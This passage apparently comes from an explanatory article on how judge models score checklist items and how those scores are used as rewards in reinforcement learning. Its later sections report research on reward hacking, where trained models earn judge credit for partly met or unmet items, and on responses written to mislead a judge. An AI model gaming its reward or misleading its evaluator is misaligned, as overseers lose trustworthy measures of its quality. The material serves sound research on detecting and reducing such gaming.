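The share barely distinguishes between clear cases, because almost everyone accepts both an email at 0.9 and one at 1. A precise share also requires a fair number of raters. With 20 raters, a share near 50% has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, or about 0.04 on the scale of degree in this example. With three raters, only four shares are possible.

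Adding more raters doesn't help if people disagree about what counts as professional. Suppose every manager finds the chatty email half professional, and half of them say "yes". Half of the managers care only about polish and find the cold email fully professional, while the rest care only about courtesy and find it not professional at all. Both emails get 50%. On a seven-point scale, the chatty email would mostly get 4s, while the cold one would get 7s and 1s. This difference matters to anyone revising the emails, because slightly more formal wording would change some of the "no" answers to "yes" for the chatty email but none for the cold one.

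Many evaluators collect several votes but keep only the final verdict. *VABench* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the voting rule changes. In this benchmark, AI models control simulated robot arms, and three annotators answer nine yes-or-no items about each attempt, such as whether the model located the right object. If three raters differ only in their thresholds for answering "yes", a unanimity rule applies the strictest rater's threshold, a majority rule applies the middle one, and a rule that accepts any "yes" applies the most lenient one.

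The choice of rule hardly changed the overall results. For each of the 12 models, the average over the nine items varied by at most 6.25 percentage points between the three rules, and the same three models scored highest under every rule. The annotators had agreed unanimously on almost 96% of the answers, so the choice of rule could affect only the few on which they disagreed.

One item was much less stable, producing 424 of the 1,259 splits. For this item, annotators judged whether the model had done a "fine-grained" analysis of details such as finger placement before touching the object. Claude Opus 5 led under majority voting with 77.9%, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 74.6%. GPT-5.6 Sol led under the unanimity rule with 62.5%. Applied to the same answers, the unanimity rule therefore lowered Opus 5's score by at least 15 points and GPT-5.6 Sol's by about 12.

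Reporting the share of "yes" votes avoids choosing a rule. The share is the average of the scores under the three rules, because an attempt with one "yes" passes under one rule, an attempt with two passes under two, and a unanimous "yes" passes under all three. But the share doesn't show why annotators disagreed. Zhang and colleagues kept only the number of votes for each answer, so nobody can check whether one strict annotator caused most of the disagreement or different people dissented each time.

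### The probability that one judge says "yes"

A judge model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" can also give a graded score. Before the model writes each token (a word or part of a word), it assigns a probability to every possible one. If it gives "yes" a probability of 0.60 and "no" 0.20, with the rest going to other tokens, the score is 0.60 divided by their total of 0.80, or 0.75. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), which studies verdicts on whether an answer is correct, adds up the probabilities of different forms of the same word and calls the sampled verdict a "one-bit degradation" of the resulting score.

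G-Eval, a method from 2023, used the same idea with rating scales. It multiplied each possible rating by its probability and added up the results, so a judge that split its probability evenly between 3 and 4 would give 3.5.

*RocketEval* (Wei, Wen and colleagues, 2025) asks a judge model about each checklist item separately and averages the probabilities of "yes", so an uncertain answer has less effect than a firm one. It uses probabilities because small judge models were so inconsistent. Over three attempts, Qwen2-1.5B gave conflicting answers to more than half of the items.

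With the small model Gemma-2-2B as judge, the resulting ranking of 12 language models correlated at 0.965 with a ranking based on people's votes, compared with 0.888 when the judge gave a direct rating. The two methods differ in their questions as well as their scoring, so this comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of probabilities. When Wei and colleagues replaced the task-specific items with six general questions, the correlation fell to 0.867, which suggests that the content of the items mattered a lot.

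Stronger evidence that the probabilities contain useful information comes from rating scales. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had four judge models compare pairs of responses for which people's preferences were known. The average of the judge's distribution was more accurate than its most likely answer in 92 of 120 cases. When GPT-4o rated each response separately on a scale from 1 to 9, the most likely ratings were tied for 17% of the pairs in one dataset. In 72% of those ties, the response people preferred had the higher average, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

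So the discarded probabilities can reflect small differences in quality. More recently, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *JudgeMoE* that scores computed from the whole distribution usually did better than single chosen scores, though the best range for the rating scale varied between judges and datasets.

The advantage shrinks if the judge reasons first. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, writing an explanation before the rating reduced the average spread of GPT-4o's distribution from 0.103 to 0.039, with the scale converted to run from 0 to 1. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) gives a likely reason. The judge reaches its verdict in the explanation and only restates it in the final token, so that token's probability may not reflect doubts that arose during the reasoning.

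### Confidence and degree

A judge may give "yes" a probability of 0.5 for different reasons. If a smudge covers most of a date in the formal email, the judge might be unsure whether the email names a date, although naming a date isn't a matter of degree. The judge can read every word of the chatty email and may be quite sure that its tone is middling. It could then give "yes" a probability of 0.5, or it could consistently apply a strict threshold and give "yes" a probability near zero. The probability therefore may not match the degree, even when the judge has assessed the degree correctly.

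Wei and colleagues treat the probability as a measure of certainty, which is the safer description. *Classificatory Sorites, Probabilistic Supervenience, and Rule-Making* (2015), a paper on vagueness, similarly distinguishes degrees of truth from the probability of giving an answer. If that probability varies at random, the result is still a single overall probability of giving the answer. For example, one judge might assign "yes" a probability of 0.5 on every run, while another assigns it 0.9 on half the runs and 0.1 on the others. Both answer "yes" half the time, so counting their answers can't distinguish steady hesitation from changing opinions.

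A judge's probabilities are calibrated if verdicts with a probability of 0.7 are right about 70% of the time. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports a calibration test on 490 pairs of responses, where the judge had to say which was better. The average gap between probability and outcome was 0.27 for token probabilities and 0.12 for probabilities that the judge stated explicitly. Most token probabilities were above 0.8 or below 0.2, so the judge seemed much too confident. The test used comparisons instead of checklist items, but it is a reason not to assume that token probabilities are accurate even as a measure of confidence.

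A borderline item may have no correct answer to calibrate against. One alternative is to predict the share of people who would say "yes". Schmidt and colleagues did something similar with their relevance scores, which came from comparisons and yes-or-no answers rather than from the probability of a "yes" token. Ideally, each score would match the share of human grades that were "useful" or better, so about 30% for documents scoring 0.3. The average gap was only 0.054. A score can therefore match people's answers well, but a predicted share, like a real one, doesn't distinguish a middling email from one that divides people.

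No published experiment seems to have separated a judge's confidence from the degree of a quality. One way to do it would be to change one while holding the other fixed. The judge would answer "Is the tone formal?" about emails that people had already rated from 1 to 7, and the researchers would record the probability of "yes" after each of these changes:

| Change | If the probability follows degree | If it follows confidence |
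|---|---|---|
| Show the judge earlier verdicts by a manager who accepts anything rated 3 or more, then ask about an email rated 4 | stays near the middle | rises towards 1 |
| Keep those verdicts and replace the email with one rated 6 | rises clearly | hardly changes, since it is already near 1 |
| Smudge the date in a formal email and ask whether the email names a date | has no middle value to take | moves towards the middle |

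The judge would have to answer each yes-or-no item without reasoning first, since an explanation could push the probability towards 0 or 1 before the researchers measured it. The judge should also rate each email from 1 to 7 in a separate request. If the first change moves the probability but leaves the rating at 4, the judge's earlier uncertainty was probably about the manager's threshold and not about the email. The results could well be mixed, with the probability following degree more closely for some judges or items than for others.

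## What happens when a model is trained on items that are only partly met?

Developers also use checklist scores to train models, so a generous "yes" affects what the model later writes. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several responses to the same prompt, and a judge model scores each one, here by its weighted share of "yes" answers. That score is the reward. A common method called GRPO compares each response's reward with the group average and makes above-average responses more likely. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, point out that a judge's mistakes only add noise when it evaluates a fixed set of responses, but that any systematic mistake becomes an incentive when its scores are used for training.

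### Why a partly met item may stay that way

Suppose an item with weight 2 asks whether an email gives a date and a reason. The points it earns depend on how the judge treats an email that has only the date:

| Email contains | Judge accepts one part | Judge requires both | Judge can give half credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Date only | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Date and reason | 2 | 2 | 2 |

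Suppose an item asks for a date and a reason, and the model gives only the date. If the judge accepts one part, adding the reason doesn't raise the score, so training doesn't encourage the model to add it. If the judge requires both, adding the reason does raise the score, but a model that never gives both scores the same with the date as without it, so training doesn't reward the partial progress.

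The same thing happens with tone. Suppose a judge marks "yes" when its estimate of an email's professionalism is above 0.5, and its estimates vary around the true value with a standard deviation of 0.1. Raising the true value from 0.5 to 0.7 increases the chance of a "yes" from 50% to about 98%. Raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 adds only about 2 percentage points. Training therefore raises professionalism to just past the threshold and has little effect after that.

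*Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) defends checklists because they allow partial credit: a response can earn one item out of three. Early in training, when most responses are poor, this helps separate bad responses from nearly complete ones. But each item is still scored yes or no, so a partly met item gets either full credit or none. Adding items averages out only independent errors, so it won't correct for a judge that habitually accepts half-finished items.

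### How often the judge gave undeserved credit

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much of a model's apparent progress came from such errors. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on medical and scientific questions. For each subject, they did one training run with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 judged the same responses on the same items, but its answers did not affect training.

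Every 25 training steps, the researchers checked which items had changed from "no" to "yes" according to the training judge. They call these items newly credited, and define:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited items that all three panel judges reject / weight of all newly credited items

If ten equally weighted items are newly credited and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40%. The results were:

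| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, therefore, most of the new credit at the end of training was for items that the panel considered unmet. The rate again rose by about 25 percentage points when Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with larger models, of 14 and 32 billion parameters.

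The rate of false credit could rise even if the model wasn't getting better at exploiting the judge. If real improvements run out while the judge's verdicts on the same unmet items keep changing, false credit will make up a larger share of new credit. But the responses also stopped improving in the medical run with the weak judge. The reward based on the panel's answers rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36, while the training judge's reward kept rising. Scores on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, rose from 0.214 to 0.293 and then fell to 0.277. With the strong judge, they ended at 0.316.

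A developer without a panel can look for the turning point in the model's own probabilities. Mahmoud and colleagues had the model write responses with the checklist in view, then compared the probabilities it assigned to those responses with and without the checklist. In every run, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward. A developer can use this gap to decide when to stop training, but it doesn't make the model complete its items.

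The panel is a stronger reference, but it still makes mistakes. On other medical and scientific responses that experts had graded, its unanimous rejections matched the experts' "fail" verdicts with a macro F1 of about 0.80. The strong training judge also scored about 0.80, so when the two disagree, the panel may well be wrong. That makes the 15–28% hard to interpret. The evidence about the weak judge is firmer, because that judge scored only 0.75 to 0.76. Mahmoud and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because all three panel judges must reject an item, but the rates are lower bounds only if the unanimous rejections are mostly correct. They also trained only once for each combination of judge and subject.

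### Partial satisfaction or plain error?

Altogether, the four runs produced 53,447 cases in which the panel unanimously rejected an item that the training judge had newly credited. For each case, GPT-5.4 read the judges' explanations and wrote one sentence about what had gone wrong, and a smaller model sorted these sentences into categories. One item from the medical data illustrates the three main ones. It required the response to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, leading to hemodilution (thinner blood). The responses in the table are invented:

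| Reason for the wrong "yes" | Share of cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Partly met compound item | 36.0% | "Plasma volume increases more than red cell mass." |
| Implicit content treated as explicit | 34.6% | "Haemoglobin concentration falls, although the body makes more red cells." |
| Imprecise matching | 29.4% | "Blood volume changes during pregnancy." |

The first response leaves out the thinning of the blood, so it only partly meets the item, but the "yes" doesn't show this. The third is on the right topic but doesn't make the required claim. Crediting it is a plain error, because nothing in the item suggests that mentioning the topic is enough.

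In about half of the middle category (16.6% of all cases), the response made the main claim but left out a required reason, contrast or qualification. These items were also partly met, which brings the total to roughly 53%. In most of the rest, the response never made the claim and the judge inferred it. Yu and colleagues give an example from a question about which part of a power station uses coal and water to make steam. They wrote a response to mislead a judge, describing the "main heat exchange vessel" but never naming the boiler, and a judge model gave it full credit. Readers may disagree about whether the description is an acceptable answer or the judge made an error.

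The 53% is only approximate. GPT-5.4 had instructions to identify the requirement that the training judge had failed to enforce, so it had little chance to report that the panel had been too strict. *MetaRubric* (2026) tests for undeserved credit more directly by removing the required evidence from a response and checking whether the item still gets a "yes".

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions. A stronger judge therefore helps but doesn't eliminate any of the types. A stricter instruction doesn't seem to be enough either, since the judges were already instructed to answer "true" only if every part of an item was met.

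### Splitting compound items

The developer can split "gives a date and a reason" into two items, so that adding the reason earns its own credit. In principle, this could prevent many of the errors on compound items and some of those where a supporting reason was missing, though it does little for tone. The judge then has to give more verdicts, and overlapping items may count the same fault twice. Yu and colleagues tell the models that write their checklists not to divide items too finely.

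It also makes it easier for a model to skip one part and earn the points elsewhere. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows this with a checklist reward for medical advice. Before any training, the researchers edited answers to 300 cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. Paraphrasing raised it by 1.1, so deleting the key advice changed the reward no more than rewording did.

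The paper attributes this to a difference in effort. If a correct decision about emergency care and a reminder to drink water carry the same weight, they earn the same reward, even though the reminder is much easier to produce. The reward therefore does not favor the harder item.

### Half marks and a gate

Yu and colleagues give partial credit but limit it for essential items. A judge model scores items that need judgement as 0, 0.5 or 1, and a program checks items with definite answers. Each item is either essential or additional. The whole reward becomes 0 if any essential item scores below 0.5, or if two or more essential items are only partly met.

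If tone and date are essential items for the chatty email, half credit for tone gives it a reward of 0.75 under the earlier weights. Improving the tone would add 0.25, whereas a generous "yes" would already have given full credit. If the email said "mid-March" and the date also scored 0.5, the gate would reduce the reward to 0. The gate's weakness is that when a judge is unsure whether to score the date 0.5 or 1, that choice could change the reward from 0 to 0.75.

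*V-Rubrics* (2026) uses a different kind of gate, in which a confirmed fault cancels the credit for other items. Gunjal and colleagues found that training on a broader set of criteria produced better results on medical questions than the simpler approach of training only on essential items. Weighting the criteria made little difference in their experiments, so weights alone may not protect the most important ones.

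Yu and colleagues tested their method on a model that answers questions about images. After training with the method on each of three datasets, the model averaged 77.7 to 78.2 on 15 benchmarks, compared with 76.4 to 77.4 when the reward depended only on a check of the final answer. Before this training, it averaged 73.5. We can't attribute these gains to half marks or the gate, because the method also added the checklist and several other changes.

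Their ablations, experiments that remove one component at a time, covered only the judge. The judge wrongly gave credit 18.0% of the time on responses designed to win undeserved credit. This rose to 21.2% without the checking programs and 22.4% when the judge could see the correct answers. The judge could use such programs on about 61% of the items in its data, but not on an item about tone.

Half marks also require a judge that assigns them reliably. Before special training, the judge chose the right credit for only 77.0% of the items that needed judgement, and training raised this to 93.1%.

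### Requiring items to hold together

Even with a good judge, the problem remains if the model can get its reward from the wrong items. In the medical run with the strong judge, Mahmoud and colleagues found that three judge models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the checklist, but preferred the untrained one on 78.4% when they didn't. On seven-point scales, the trained model's responses scored 1.07 points higher for completeness but 2.91 lower for conciseness and 0.85 lower for accuracy. Items that reward including something carried about 90% of the checklists' weight, and Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the missing penalties explain the decline.

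*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead attributes the problem to adding up separate items. Its method, ProRubric, sorts each checklist into two to five groups and rewrites each group as a short description of what the response must achieve. The judge gives one verdict per group, and a group earns credit only if the response meets everything in its description. Each description ends with a clause naming a failure, such as delaying urgent care, that makes the response fail the group regardless of what else it contains.

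Suppose a group contains only the date and the reason, and the model includes the date 90% of the time and the reason 20% of the time, independently. If the group has a weight of 1, the expected reward is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. Including the reason 10 percentage points more often adds 0.09, while the same increase for the date adds 0.02. With two separate items of weight 0.5, either improvement would add 0.05. Grouping therefore gives more reward for improving the part the model omits more often, provided that the judge notices when it is missing.

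The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with several versions of the reward. Coverage is the score on detailed items for each medical case. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that physicians wrote and that training did not use, such as whether the response states an emergency referral clearly. The figures are averages over three training runs, except for the untrained model:

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
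|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Separate items, added up | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Separate items with a shorter response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Separate items with new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Original items in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Whole checklist, scored 1–10 | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric without most failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |
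| ProRubric with groups scored 0–3 | 36.3 | 35.1 |

Grouping the items without changing their wording recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points of lost appropriateness, while shortening responses and changing the weights recovered almost nothing. How the items are combined therefore matters, but it doesn't explain the whole loss, since even ProRubric left the model well below its level before training. A single overall score did equally well, so the benefit may come from not rewarding each item separately rather than from requiring every item to be met.

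Grouping items can also leave the model too little to learn from. With a single group, every response received the same reward in about two-thirds of the sets that GRPO compares, so the checklist gave no signal about which response was better. ProRubric scored 61.1 on ResearchQA, a benchmark that rewards broad coverage of the scientific literature, compared with 62.9 for separate items.

Grouping also creates compound items, which training judges often credit when only part is present. In the editing test, satisfying an item only in part added 3.3 points under ProRubric and 2.2 under separate items. This small difference gives no sign that grouping stopped rewarding partial work. A developer could instead have the judge answer each item separately and use a program to check that every answer in a group is "yes". This would prevent the judge from overlooking an item, but the result would still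 depend on the judge getting every item right. ProRubric's judge gives only the group verdict, and none of the ablations tests this alternative.

### Yes-or-no and graded rewards on the same items

The last row of the ablation table comes closest to a direct comparison of the two formats. ProRubric and the version scored from 0 to 3 used the same rewritten groups and differed by 0.5 points on appropriateness and 0.1 on coverage. Individual ProRubric runs ranged from 34.5 to 39.8 on appropriateness, so three runs per version could easily miss a difference of a few points.

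The result also depended on the judge. A judge from the same family as the training judge gave the graded version 78.7 for appropriateness and ProRubric 75.9. That judge tended to favour longer responses, and the graded version's responses were longer. A judge from a third family scored the two almost equally, at 20.1 and 20.3.

*Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (2025) reports that yes-or-no items led to better results on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, than a Likert rating did. But the items also broke the evaluation into explicit criteria, so the yes-or-no format may not account for all of the improvement.

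No published experiment seems to have trained models on the same narrow items with yes-or-no rewards in one condition and graded rewards in the other. Such an experiment would need to measure how often items that were partly met before training are fully met afterwards, which an overall score can't show. If the incentive argument is right, training with graded rewards should lead to more of these items being fully met, at least when the yes-or-no judge accepts partial work. People would have to check the results, because the training judge may not distinguish partly met items from fully met ones.
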